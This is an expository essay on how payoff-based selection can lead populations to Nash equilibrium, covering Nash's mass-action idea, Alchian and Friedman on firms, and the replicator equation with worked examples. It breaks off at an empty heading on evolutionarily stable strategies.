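# Can Selection by Payoffs Produce Nash Equilibrium Without Reasoning?

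## Nash equilibrium and the idea of reaching it without reasoning

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's payoff depends on the others' actions as well as its own. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a state in which every strategy in use is a best response to the play of the others, so nobody could earn more by changing strategy alone. The mathematician John Nash introduced it around 1950 as a graduate student at Princeton. Economists now use it to analyse auctions, bargaining and markets with few sellers, and biologists use it to analyse contests between animals.

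The usual explanation for why players would play a Nash equilibrium is that they know the rules and what each outcome is worth, and work out what the others will do. A rival explanation requires no reasoning. If strategies that earn more become more common, because their users survive, expand or leave more offspring, while strategies that earn less die out, a population might arrive at a Nash equilibrium even though none of its members ever worked out a best response. The economists Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) argued along these lines about firms, and evolutionary game theorists later extended the idea to games in general.

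### A trading game

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that determines each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete way of playing the game, and a player can follow one out of fixed habit without having chosen it. A payoff is what a player gets from using a strategy against the other players' strategies, measured in a stated unit such as profit or offspring.

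Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Traders meet in pairs to bargain over a deal worth 4 in all. A cautious trader never lets a profitable deal slip. A bold trader holds out for the larger share, even at the risk of losing the deal. Two cautious traders split the gains evenly, a bold trader takes 3 from a cautious one and leaves 1, and two bold traders fail to agree and get nothing. (Biologists know the same structure as the Hawk-Dove game, with two animals contesting a resource.)

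| Payoff to a trader who is | against a bold trader | against a cautious trader |
|---|---|---|
| bold | 0 | 3 |
| cautious | 1 | 2 |

A best response is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other, given what the other players do. The best response to a cautious trader is to be bold, which earns 3 rather than 2, and the best response to a bold trader is to be cautious, which earns 1 rather than 0. Two traders who play the same strategy are therefore not in equilibrium, because either could earn more by switching. One bold trader facing one cautious trader is a strict equilibrium, which means that each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's, so either would earn less by switching.

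That lopsided pairing needs something to settle who plays which part, such as sellers always being bold and buyers always cautious. If the traders all belong to one population, meet at random, and carry no mark that tells one side from the other, we should look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which the same description of play holds for both sides. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, concedes that in a single encounter it looks more natural for one player to yield to the other, but treats the symmetric equilibrium as the relevant one for natural selection in a population that meets in random pairs.

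To find the symmetric equilibrium, let *p* be the share of bold traders. The population state is the list of shares, here *p* bold and 1 − *p* cautious. A bold trader gets 3 when its partner is cautious and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is 3(1 − *p*). A cautious trader averages 1 × *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*. The two averages are equal, at 1.5, when *p* is one half. At any other value of *p*, a strategy in use earns less than the alternative, so it is not a best response. The only symmetric equilibrium is therefore half bold and half cautious.

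Game theorists traditionally describe the same equilibrium as a mixed strategy, in which each trader tosses a coin to decide whether to bargain boldly or cautiously. In the population version, half the traders are always bold and the other half are always cautious, so a trader who meets a random partner faces the same odds as against a coin-tosser.

Traders earn less at this equilibrium than the 2 each they would get if all of them were cautious, because a quarter of all meetings pair two bold traders and waste the whole deal. The equilibrium is also not strict. A trader facing the half-and-half population earns 1.5 with either strategy, so no individual has a positive reason to keep their current one. If anything holds the population at half and half, it is that a strategy earns less than the other when it becomes too common. At 60 per cent bold, a bold trader averages 1.2 and a cautious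 one 1.4. At 40 per cent bold, the figures are 1.8 and 1.6.

### Maximizing, and being right about the others

For players who reason, equilibrium has two requirements, which Mailath calls maximization and consistency. Each player must do the best they can given what they expect the others to do, and those expectations must be correct.

A player can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose two traders who have never met will bargain only once. Each believes the other is cautious, so each plays bold, the best response to a cautious trader, and both get nothing. Their reasoning was sound, but their beliefs about each other were wrong. The opposite failure is a trader who knows that the partner is cautious but splits the gains evenly out of habit, and so gets 1 less than by playing bold.

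Suppose each trader knows the payoffs, knows that the other maximizes, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. This rules out any strategy that no sensible expectation could support. In the trading game it rules out nothing, because bold is right for a trader who expects caution and cautious is right for one who expects boldness, so the traders can't reason their way to correct expectations from this knowledge alone. Mailath thinks that in most games this kind of reasoning does little to narrow down behaviour.

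Talking beforehand is of limited help. If the traders agree that both will be cautious, each can earn 3 by being bold if the other keeps the agreement. If they agreed that one would be bold and the other cautious, they would keep the agreement, but each wants to be the bold one.

Nash gave an argument for equilibrium based on reasoning, which Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) set out in their Nobel seminar, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. Suppose a game has exactly one rational prediction, and the players can deduce it. If knowing the prediction gave some player a reason to depart from it, that player would do so and the prediction would be wrong. So the prediction must be a Nash equilibrium. The argument requires that there be exactly one rational prediction, but the trading game has three equilibria: the half-and-half mixture and the two pairings of bold with cautious.

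*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions on players' knowledge under which Nash equilibrium follows. The first result is almost a restatement of the definition: if every player maximizes their payoff, knows their own payoffs and knows which strategies the others have chosen, the choices form an equilibrium. The theorem for two players replaces knowledge of choices with knowledge of conjectures, which are the probabilities each player assigns to the other's possible choices. If both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that differences between the players' beliefs come only from differences in their information, and that the conjectures be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them,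 everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

People sometimes know what the other side expects of them. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, though they put little weight on such cases. Mailath thinks that assuming players know each other's conjectures is hardly better than assuming equilibrium outright, and that seems right for one-off dealings between strangers. But Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient for equilibrium, not necessary, and they point out that players may "blunder into" one while knowing very little. The selection argument is, in effect, that we should expect this to happen in a large population given enough time.

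### Nash's "mass action"

Nash had already sketched a way to avoid the problem of expectations in a couple of pages near the end of his 1950 doctoral thesis, but he never published it elsewhere. As a result, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, who brought game theory into the study of evolution in 1973, did not at first see how their equilibrium concept related to his.

Nash called the idea the "mass-action" interpretation. It drops the assumption that participants know the structure of the game, or have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". Each position in the game has a whole population instead of a single individual (in the trading game, where the positions are alike, one population serves for both). Each time the game is played, the participants are drawn at random from these populations. Nash assumes that each strategy is used with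 a stable average frequency. Since participants in different positions do not collude, the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of their separate frequencies. Each participant is therefore in the same situation as a player whose opponents use mixed strategies, with these frequencies as the probabilities.

The participants "accumulate empirical information" about how well the various strategies do. Once they have this information, Nash writes, "they will employ only optimal pure strategies" (a pure strategy involves no randomizing). Every strategy with a positive share is therefore a best response to the average play, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

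Nash's participants still reason a little, since they keep track of which strategies earn the highest payoffs and switch to the best one. Experience meets the consistency requirement, because participants who have seen enough play don't need to guess what the others will do, but they must still maximize. The passage also takes the stable frequencies as given. It establishes that *if* play has settled down among people who learn which strategies do best, it has settled at an equilibrium, and it leaves open whether play settles down at all. Bernergård and Wärneryd (2011), in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*, remark that Nash was not very explicit about any selection process that would lead to equilibrium, and that several readers have taken him to describe people who respond as best they can to the current state of the population. Nash himself expected only "some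 sort of approximate equilibrium", since both the information and the frequencies would be imperfect.

### The selection argument

The next step is to also drop the assumption that participants maximize. The traders now learn nothing and compare nothing, and each is bold or cautious for life. If the strategy with the higher payoff still spreads because the traders who carry it grow, the population may reach the same equilibrium that Nash's observant participants would have reached. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

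1. Strategies vary. The population contains different ones, or mutants bring them in (a mutant is a rare new strategy that enters by copying error, experiment or the arrival of newcomers), and the best responses are among them.
2. Strategies persist or are copied. Those who carry a strategy keep it, or pass it on, for long enough that its payoff can affect how common it becomes.
3. Higher payoff means faster growth.
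4. One individual's strategy does not alter the play it meets. Everyone faces the same population, whatever they themselves do.
5. Conditions last long enough. The payoffs stay put while the shares change.
6. Therefore, what persists is a best response to the population state, and the population is at a Nash equilibrium.

The argument works in the trading game. If every trader starts out cautious and a few bold newcomers arrive, the newcomers earn about 3 while the locals earn about 2, so the newcomers' share rises. As it rises, they meet each other more often and lose more deals, until their advantage disappears when they make up half the population. The replicator equation is the standard way to make the third premise exact. It sets the growth rate of a strategy's share equal to the strategy's payoff minus the population average.

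The argument can just as easily fail. If no newcomers arrive, the all-cautious population stays cautious forever, although anyone who tried boldness would do better. If traders chose their manner each morning without regard to the day before, yesterday's profits would not affect today's shares. Bold traders' profits would also fail to increase their share if they spent the money while cautious traders used theirs to open new stalls. The equilibrium itself can also change. Suppose a failed negotiation between two bold traders begins to cost each of them 1. The equilibrium share of bold traders drops from a half to a third. If such costs come and go faster than the shares can adjust, the population will always be moving toward an equilibrium that no longer exists.

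The fourth premise matters because nobody bargains with themselves, so in a small population a bold trader meets slightly fewer bold partners than a cautious trader does. Bernergård and Wärneryd show that some equilibria of the large-population game disappear once one allows for this. In the trading game the equilibrium survives, but selection does not reach it. Suppose there are ten traders, six bold and four cautious. A bold trader has four cautious traders among nine possible partners and averages 12/9. A cautious trader has six bold and three cautious partners and also averages 12/9, so growth by payoff leaves the mixture unchanged. Yet a bold trader who turned cautious would face five bold and four cautious partners and average 13/9, so the six bold traders are not playing a best response. The equilibrium for ten traders is five bold and five cautious, but selection moves the population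 away from it because the bold traders average 15/9 and the cautious ones 13/9. With a thousand traders, the payoffs are equal at 501 bold, one more than the equilibrium number.

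## Alchian's and Friedman's argument about firms

### The dispute over marginal analysis

The selection argument entered modern economics through a dispute about whether businessmen think the way economists' models describe. In the standard theory, a firm expands each activity until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. For example, it hires workers until the last one brings in just as much revenue as that worker costs. Economists call this marginal analysis, and a firm that follows it earns the largest profit it can.

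In 1939 two economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production, not by equating marginal cost with marginal revenue. Richard Lester extended the criticism to wages and employment in 1946. Marginal analysis implies that employers use less labour when wages rise, but Lester's evidence, some of it from mailed questionnaires, suggested that they hardly reacted.

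Fritz Machlup defended the theory the same year. Looking back on the dispute in *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) returned to his best-remembered argument, about a driver overtaking a truck. A full theory of overtaking would include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration available. A real driver just sizes up the situation and goes ahead, and a businessman can likewise act on costs and revenues that he never calculates. Machlup added that the theory is about drivers as a group. If fog comes down on a road with many cars, we can predict that traffic will slow, but not that any particular driver will.

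Armen Alchian, who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, went through Lester's and Machlup's articles with a class. As he later summarized them, Lester argued that the theory must be wrong because businessmen do not think in terms of marginal cost, and Machlup argued that it must be right because they do. Alchian thought both positions irrelevant. He thought his own answer too obvious to publish, but his colleague Stephen Enke urged him to write it down. Levallois (2008) tells this history in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* and notes that Milton Friedman refereed Alchian's article for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

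### Why "maximize profit" gives no guidance

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian begins by arguing that nobody can follow the instruction to maximize profit when the future is uncertain. Each action has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. Suppose a manufacturer can build one of two plants. The first will earn either 60 or 140, with equal chances, and the second either 85 or 95. The first plant has the higher average, 100 against 90, but it has an even chance of earning less than the second. Alchian says that asking which of two such prospects is the maximum is "a nonsensical question."

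We can say afterward which plant earned more, so "maximum profit" can describe an outcome. But it can guide the choice between plants beforehand only if one plant's worst possible result is better than the other's best.

The manufacturer could choose the plant with the higher average profit. Alchian replies that this ignores the spread of results, and therefore the uncertainty that caused the problem. He is right that "maximize profit" does not by itself tell anyone to go by the average. But a manufacturer who has decided to go by the average has a usable rule, so Alchian goes too far when he calls profit maximization "meaningless" as a guide to action.

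Alchian had met the problem in practice. In the late 1940s, at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, he tested formulas for predicting how much labour it would take to build an aircraft. Levallois reports that the predictions for a run of a thousand aircraft were wrong by 25 per cent on average. If two designs differ in cost by less than that, such estimates can't show which is cheaper.

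### Survival among actual rivals

Alchian instead asks which firms last, leaving aside how they decide. A firm that takes in more than it spends can carry on, and one that keeps losing money has to close, whether the result came from good judgement or accident. Making a profit is easier than maximizing it, and Alchian complains that economists had confused the two. He writes that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors.

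Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by randomly chosen roads to see how much survival can explain without foresight. Only one road has petrol stations. Everyone on the other roads soon runs out of fuel, so all the remaining traffic is on that one. An economist who knew which road had petrol could have predicted this without knowing anything about the travellers. An onlooker might call those still moving wise or efficient, though they were just lucky. If petrol then becomes available on a different road instead, travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed route.

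Alchian uses the same reasoning to settle Lester's dispute with Machlup. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully tells an investigator that he has not adjusted his workforce. For illustration, say half the firms in an industry use ten workers and one machine, and the other half use six workers and three machines to make the same output. At a wage of 10 and a cost of 20 per machine, both kinds spend 120. When the wage rises to 12, the firms with ten workers spend 140 and the firms with six spend 132. If more of the labour-heavy firms fail, the average workforce falls from eight towards six. Lester's questionnaires would not have detected this fall, because it comes from firms closing rather than from any firm changing its workforce.

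Edith Penrose, the first economist to publish a criticism, objected in 1952 that anyone who knew which firms would survive would also know how to make a profit. *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon, 2023) recounts Alchian's reply that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a given case. That seems a good answer, because the economist in the wage example knows that firms with fewer workers have gained an advantage but may not know how to run a factory with six workers.

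### Luck that looks like skill

Alchian argues that even a firm that has lasted a century could owe its survival entirely to luck, and he illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. Alchian writes that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years.

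These figures are a little high but of the right order of magnitude. The chance that the first winner is still ahead after *n* tosses is about √(2/(π*n*)). Ten years of eight-hour days contain about 105 million tosses, which makes the chance roughly 1 in 13,000, or about 78 of the million pairs. After a thousand years, about 8 pairs remain. The formula also explains why the remaining leads look durable even though no player is better than any other. A player who has stayed ahead for ten years has an even chance of staying ahead for another thirty, and one who has stayed ahead for a century has an even chance of staying ahead for three more.

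Alchian concludes that a firm's age is no evidence of foresight until we know how many firms started out and what risks they ran. The coin-tossing example is also a problem for anyone who wants to infer the best strategy from the survivors, because the coin-tossers all do the same thing and those who last have no winning habit to pass on. The travellers take different roads, and their choice of road affects how they fare. We can learn what the market rewards from the habits of an industry's survivors only if they are more like the travellers.

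Levallois says that the logic of Alchian's article comes from statistical physics, in which single molecules move unpredictably while the gas as a whole obeys simple laws, and that the biology is mostly phrasing. Alchian told Penrose that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy.

### Imitation, and trial and error

Alchian uses random behaviour to explain his argument and does not think that real managers act at random. But he points out that when evidence is poor, even careful people reach different conclusions, so their choices taken together may look random. He then adds two ways managers adapt.

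One is imitation. Firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up, an accounting ratio or an advertising policy. Some copy badly, and now and then a bad copy works better than the original, so others copy that. Alchian treats imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, innovation as the counterpart of mutation, and positive profit as the counterpart of natural selection. (Whether copying by people who compare results is still selection is a separate question.)

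The other is trial and error, in which a manager hopes to reach the maximum by keeping the changes that help and dropping the ones that hurt. Alchian says this works only if at least two conditions hold. First, the manager must be able to tell a success from a failure, which means comparing the result with what other actions would have brought. A baker who raises prices in the month a rival closes can't tell whether the increase helped, because profits might have risen even more at the old prices.

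The second condition is that the path to the best position rises all the way. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock, but to reach the top of the mound it may first have to go down. A firm faces the same problem if new machinery would raise its earnings only after a year of losses. Alchian can't prove that business life fails these conditions, but he finds the evidence "overwhelmingly unfavorable". If the environment keeps changing, a firm can't compare its results even with its own past results. What works may still emerge in the market, because many firms try many things and some survive, but the individual firm doesn't find it by searching.

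He therefore warns economists against assuming that a practice is optimal because it survives. How common a way of doing business becomes depends on how likely firms are to try it, as well as on how likely it is to survive. He allows that enough random actions might include the best one, just as somebody among enough random bettors will win all eight races at a track. With eight horses in each race, a random bettor wins all eight about once in 17 million attempts. He writes that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen.

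On this view, an economist can predict the direction of change. After a wage rise, for example, firms that use less labour should grow relative to the others. Alchian cautions that our confidence in such a prediction should depend on how close firms were to the old optimum before the change.

### Friedman's leaves, billiard player and firms

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, instead wants economists to judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions describe reality. He cites the quarrel over marginal analysis as one example of wasted effort, because most contributors argued about how businessmen make decisions and few checked what happened to employment. He thinks questioning businessmen about their decisions is about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

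Friedman illustrates the point with the leaves on a tree. He suggests that we can predict where they will be densest by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get "given the position of its neighbors", knows the relevant physics, and can move to any free spot. Leaves do none of this, but because they grow only where there is sun, the result is the same as if they had chosen their places.

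The words about neighbours describe a best response, since the light a spot receives depends on where the other leaves are. If light is the payoff, a tree is in Nash equilibrium when every leaf has the best available position given the positions of all the others. Friedman does not make this connection. His hypothesis also does not imply that the tree as a whole catches as much light as it could, since a leaf may gain by shading its neighbours.

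Friedman's next example is an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by supposing that he knows the mathematics of angles and collisions. If asked how he chooses his shots, the player may say that he just figures them out, and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck. We trust the prediction because a player whose shots didn't roughly match the mathematics would not be an expert. The mechanism differs from that of the leaves, because the player presumably became good through practice, which doesn't require a population of players to change.

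Friedman thinks that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their goods and maximized expected returns. He accepts Alchian's point that nobody can maximize profit in advance, and uses "expected returns" to cover the various ways of ranking uncertain prospects. The actual cause of a firm's behaviour may be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". A business whose behaviour happens to match maximization prospers and can expand, while others tend to lose resources and can last only with money from outside. Friedman concludes that, given natural selection, economists can accept the maximization hypothesis largely because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival".

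Friedman gives selection less weight as evidence than the many occasions on which economists have used the hypothesis without its implications failing, though he admits that this record is hard to document.

In Friedman's passage on firms, successful firms grow as well as survive. But he leaves out the firm that earns less than it could and still covers its costs. That firm does not maximize, yet it need not lose resources, and by Alchian's standard it survives. Friedman also moves quickly from behaviour that happens to be right once to a business that prospers. The economist Sidney Winter later questioned this step.

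### Enke's intermediate position

Enke filled the gap in a 1951 article. Blume and Easley quote his argument at length in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). He wrote that if firms are "in active competition with one another", in the long run only those that have come close to the optimum, by luck or by skill, will earn enough to survive. Economists can then predict aggregate outcomes as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profit. He excluded isolated monopolies from this argument.

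Suppose some firms can make a product for 6 a unit, others for 7 and others for 8, where these costs include the return that owners need to stay in business. The price is 10, so all of them make money. If each firm has a town to itself, all of them can survive indefinitely. If they sell in the same market and use their profits to expand, output grows and the price falls. Firms with costs of 8 lose money once the price drops below 8, and firms with costs of 7 lose money once it drops below 7. Expansion stops at a price of 6, when only the firms with the lowest costs can cover them. To survive in the shared market, a firm must therefore make as much profit as any firm in the industry can, whereas some profit was enough when each firm had its own town.

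The argument still has limits. If a method that costs only 5 exists but no firm has tried it, the firms with costs of 6 survive, so Alchian's question about what has been tried still applies. The lower-cost firms, like the bold traders, must also put their profits into growth. Otherwise the price stays at 10 and every firm survives. According to Garcia Gojon, Penrose argued in 1953 that selection gives the results of marginal analysis only under intense competition. She objected that Alchian had simply assumed such competition, and that this assumption was not reasonable for firms acting at random.

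Alchian distrusted this argument. A year before Enke's article, he wrote that equating positive with maximum profit under perfect competition relied on "a very implausible assumption". Later readers disagree about how much his view differed from Friedman's. Vromen (2011), in *Allusions to Evolution*, holds that Alchian used selection to warn economists against overconfidence in the maximization hypothesis, while Friedman used it to give them more confidence. Levallois thinks the two views were closer, and takes Alchian to mean that an industry will in time consist only of maximizing firms. Vromen's reading fits the article better, because Alchian insists on the difference between positive and maximum profit and ends with doubts about convergence. But some of Alchian's sentences support Levallois's reading, such as his remark that survival may push firms toward an optimum they can't know.

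### When the best choice depends on the others

Neither Alchian nor Friedman claims that firms reach a Nash equilibrium, and their simplest examples don't require the concept. The only road with petrol is the right one however many travellers take it. In the unit-cost example, firms affect one another through the price, but a unit cost of 6 is better than 7 at any price, so the optimum stays the same as selection moves the industry toward it. Friedman's firms have rivals, but the rivals enter his argument only through the demand for each firm's goods, and each firm acts as if it knew that demand.

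We can change the Chicago example so that how well a truck does depends on how many others take the same road. Suppose 900 trucks split evenly between a north road, where the petrol stations sell 6,000 gallons a day in total, and a south road, where they sell 3,000. The trucks on each road share its petrol equally, and each truck needs 5 gallons a day to keep going. Each northern truck gets 13.3 gallons and each southern truck gets 6.7. All of them survive, so if survival is the only test, nothing changes, even though any southern driver would do better in the north. If 700 trucks had gone north instead, they would get 8.6 gallons each, the 200 in the south would get 15 each, and the south would be the better road. So an economist who knew where the petrol was could not say which road to take without also knowing how many trucks were on each.

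There is no longer a single optimum, because the best response can change as the population state changes. To reach equilibrium, the trucks must not only survive but also multiply faster where they earn more. Suppose owners with petrol to spare put more trucks on the road they already use. The number on the north road rises faster at first, and both roads fill up until each truck gets only the 5 gallons it needs, with 1,200 trucks in the north and 600 in the south. No owner could then gain by moving a truck to the other road, so the trucks are in Nash equilibrium even though no owner ever compared the two roads.

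This works out well because each road becomes less attractive as it fills. If oil companies opened new stations wherever traffic was heaviest, the road that started with more trucks might keep increasing its lead in traffic, even if the other could have served everybody better. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whom Blume and Easley quote, saw a difficulty for economists who use selection to support standard theory. Which decision rules are most profitable may depend on market conditions, and selection changes those conditions because the firms that do well come to make up more of the market. Neither Alchian's nor Friedman's reasoning rules out a market in which the most profitable strategy keeps changing and each strategy's share never settles. Whether the shares settle depends on how the payoffs change with them, and on how fast each strategy grows when it earns more than the others.

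## How growth in proportion to payoff leads to Nash equilibrium

### Deriving the replicator equation

Suppose traders never change the way they bargain, but occasionally take on apprentices, who learn to bargain the same way and later trade on their own. Traders who earn more can afford more apprentices. We can turn this into an equation just by counting traders.

Let *n*ᵢ be the number of traders who use strategy *i*, *N* the number of all traders, and *x*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*N* the strategy's share. Let *u*ᵢ be the average payoff of strategy *i* in the current population state. Even traders who earned nothing would train a few apprentices and eventually retire, and *b* is the difference between those two rates. Each unit of payoff adds one to the growth rate. The number of traders with strategy *i* then changes according to

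d*n*ᵢ/d*t* = (*b* + *u*ᵢ) *n*ᵢ

The whole population grows at the rate *b* + *ū*, where *ū* is the average payoff of all traders (each *u*ᵢ weighted by its share *x*ᵢ). A share is a ratio, and the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom. So the share of strategy *i* grows at the rate (*b* + *u*ᵢ) − (*b* + *ū*). The *b* cancels, which leaves the replicator equation:

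d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *ū*)

Because *b* cancels, a boom or a tax that affects all traders equally does not change the shares. If traders put only half of their profits into apprentices, every change takes twice as long, but the population passes through the same states.

The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published the equation in 1978 to describe natural selection among animals. Sandholm writes that Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later named it, following Richard Dawkins, and noticed that ecologists and geneticists had used closely related equations for decades.

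A population of constant size can follow the same path as a growing one. Suppose a newborn replaces each individual that dies. If the chance that the newborn carries strategy *i* is proportional to the total payoff of all who use *i*, the result is the replicator equation with the right-hand side divided by the average payoff *ū*, so the population moves faster along the path when *ū* is low. Some kinds of imitation also produce the replicator equation, without births or deaths. In every version, the equation describes a large population, in which the luck of individual births and deaths averages out.

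### The trading game in motion

If *x* is the share of bold traders in the trading game, they average 3(1 − *x*), as before, and cautious traders 2 − *x*, so the bold traders' lead is 1 − 2*x*. Their lead over the population average is smaller, because the average includes the bold traders themselves. It equals (1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*), and the replicator equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*)

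The last factor determines the direction of change. It is positive when fewer than half the traders are bold, negative when more than half are, and zero when exactly half are. The factors *x* and 1 − *x* make change slow when either kind of trader is rare.

At *x* = 0.1, bold traders earn 2.7 and cautious traders 1.9, and the bold share rises at 0.072 per unit of time. At *x* = 0.9, bold traders earn 0.3 and cautious traders 1.1, and the bold share falls at the same rate. Solving the equation from these two starting points gives the following shares of bold traders, in per cent.

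| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting from 10 per cent | 10.0 | 18.6 | 28.0 | 35.7 | 44.6 | 49.6 |
| starting from 90 per cent | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.0 | 64.3 | 55.4 | 50.4 |

Both paths approach the symmetric Nash equilibrium without reaching it. On the path that starts at 90 per cent, the *number* of bold traders may grow throughout, since they still earn something, but their share falls because cautious traders multiply faster.

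This process can lower a population's average payoff. In the trading game the average is 2(1 − *x*²), so it falls from 1.98 to 1.5 on the path that starts at 10 per cent bold. Each bold newcomer gains at the expense of the traders it meets. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) warn against picturing evolution as a climb toward higher fitness, because a population whose payoffs depend on the shares need not be improving in any sense.

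### Three links to Nash equilibrium

The trading game is one case. To say something about games in general, we need to distinguish states where the population stands still from states to which it returns. A rest point is a population state that the dynamic leaves unchanged. A rest point is stable if states that start close to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. Three results connect these ideas with Nash equilibrium:

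- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a path starts with all strategies present and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.

A Nash equilibrium is a rest point. Every strategy in use is a best response, so all of them earn the same payoff, which is also the average. Each therefore has *u*ᵢ − *ū* = 0, and its share does not change. A strategy that nobody uses has *x*ᵢ = 0, and its share stays at zero because nobody is there to pass it on.

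The other two results depend on what happens near a state that is *not* a Nash equilibrium. In such a state, some of the population uses a strategy that is not a best response, so a best response *j* earns more than the average. Payoffs change smoothly with the shares, so *j* beats the average by at least some fixed margin *c* in all states close enough to this one. As long as the population stays in that neighbourhood, the share of *j* grows at a rate of at least *c*, so it multiplies by at least e^(*ct*) in time *t*. A share can't exceed one, so if *j* is present at all, the population must leave the neighbourhood.

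A stable rest point must therefore be a Nash equilibrium, because adding a few users of *j* near any other rest point would make the population move away. The limit of a converging path must also be a Nash equilibrium if *j* is present at the start. A converging path eventually enters each neighbourhood of its limit and stays there, which we have just seen is impossible if the limit is not an equilibrium and *j* is present. And *j* remains present, because a share that shrinks at a limited percentage rate never reaches zero in finite time.

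In the all-cautious population, for example, bold newcomers have a margin close to 1. Even if only one trader in a million is bold at first, the bold share reaches 10 per cent after about 12 units of time.

Taylor and Jonker first studied how the equation's rest points relate to equilibrium. John Nachbar proved in 1990 that the result about converging paths holds for a much wider class of dynamics. Jörgen Weibull's 1995 textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory* collects the results and their proofs.

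The wider class of payoff-monotone dynamics matters because nobody expects firms or animals to multiply in exact proportion to profit or food. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, defines these dynamics by the condition that one strategy's share grows at least as fast in percentage terms as another's if and only if the first strategy earns at least as much. The difference in growth need not be proportional to the difference in payoff. All three links in the argument still hold. The growth rates of the shares, weighted by the shares, must average zero because the shares always add up to one. Away from equilibrium, a best response grows faster than some strategy in use and no slower than any other, so its own growth rate must be positive, and the argument about leaving the neighbourhood still applies.

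Payoff-monotone dynamics can move a population at different speeds. With three or more strategies, they can also move it along different paths, so two of them can take the same starting population to different equilibria.

None of the three results guarantees that the population converges. A single population with only two strategies always converges under any payoff-monotone dynamic, because its state is described by one share, which can only move up or down and can't pass through a rest point. With three strategies, the shares may circle forever, as later examples show. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues restate the result that asymptotically stable states are Nash equilibria, but stress that many equilibria do not attract the population.

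### A growing strategy need not be a best response

On the way to equilibrium, a strategy spreads whenever it beats the average, even if another strategy does better. Mailath points out that a strategy that isn't the best can spread this way only when there are three or more strategies. With two, the one that beats the average is also the best.

Suppose the firms with unit costs of 8 produce 98 per cent of the industry's output, those with costs of 6 and 7 produce 1 per cent each, and output grows in proportion to profit per unit. The price may fall as the industry expands, but it falls equally for every firm, so it cancels out of the replicator equation, just as *b* did, and only the differences in cost matter.

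The average unit cost starts at 7.97. Firms with a cost of 7 are 0.97 below that, so their share grows rapidly at first, even though a cost of 6 is better at every price. Their share peaks at nearly 5 per cent shortly after time 2, when the average cost has fallen to 7. After that, they earn less than average and lose share to the firms with a cost of 6. By time 5, their share is under 1 per cent.

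A strategy's growth shows only that it does better than the current average. Early on, the firms with costs of 7 gain share year after year, but this doesn't show that their method is the best available. The three links don't support that inference either, because they concern states in which the population has settled.

### Rest points that are not equilibria, and equilibria that do not last

A rest point of the replicator equation need not be a Nash equilibrium. A population in which everybody uses the same strategy is a rest point whatever the payoffs, because the only strategy in use earns the average. In the trading game, all-cautious and all-bold are both rest points, but neither is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. More generally, the population stops changing whenever all the strategies in use earn the same, even if an unused strategy would earn more. A path that starts without some strategy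 can therefore converge to a state that is an equilibrium only of the smaller game without that strategy.

An equilibrium can also be unstable. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives an example with two strategies, A and B, which we can think of as not having a telephone and having one. Telephones are free, and an owner gets a payoff of 1 from meeting another owner and 0 otherwise. If nobody has a telephone, getting one doesn't change a person's payoff, so the state is a weak Nash equilibrium. Once a few people have telephones, their average payoff is *x*, the share of owners, while everyone else gets 0. The replicator equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *x*²(1 − *x*), which is positive for every *x* between 0 and 1, so the share of owners grows toward 1 however small it is at the start.

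An unstable equilibrium can look stable for a long time, though. Starting from one person in a thousand, telephone owners need about 1,000 units of time to reach a quarter of the population. Bold traders who invade a cautious population from the same starting share need fewer than seven, because their advantage is large from the beginning and does not depend on meeting each other.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

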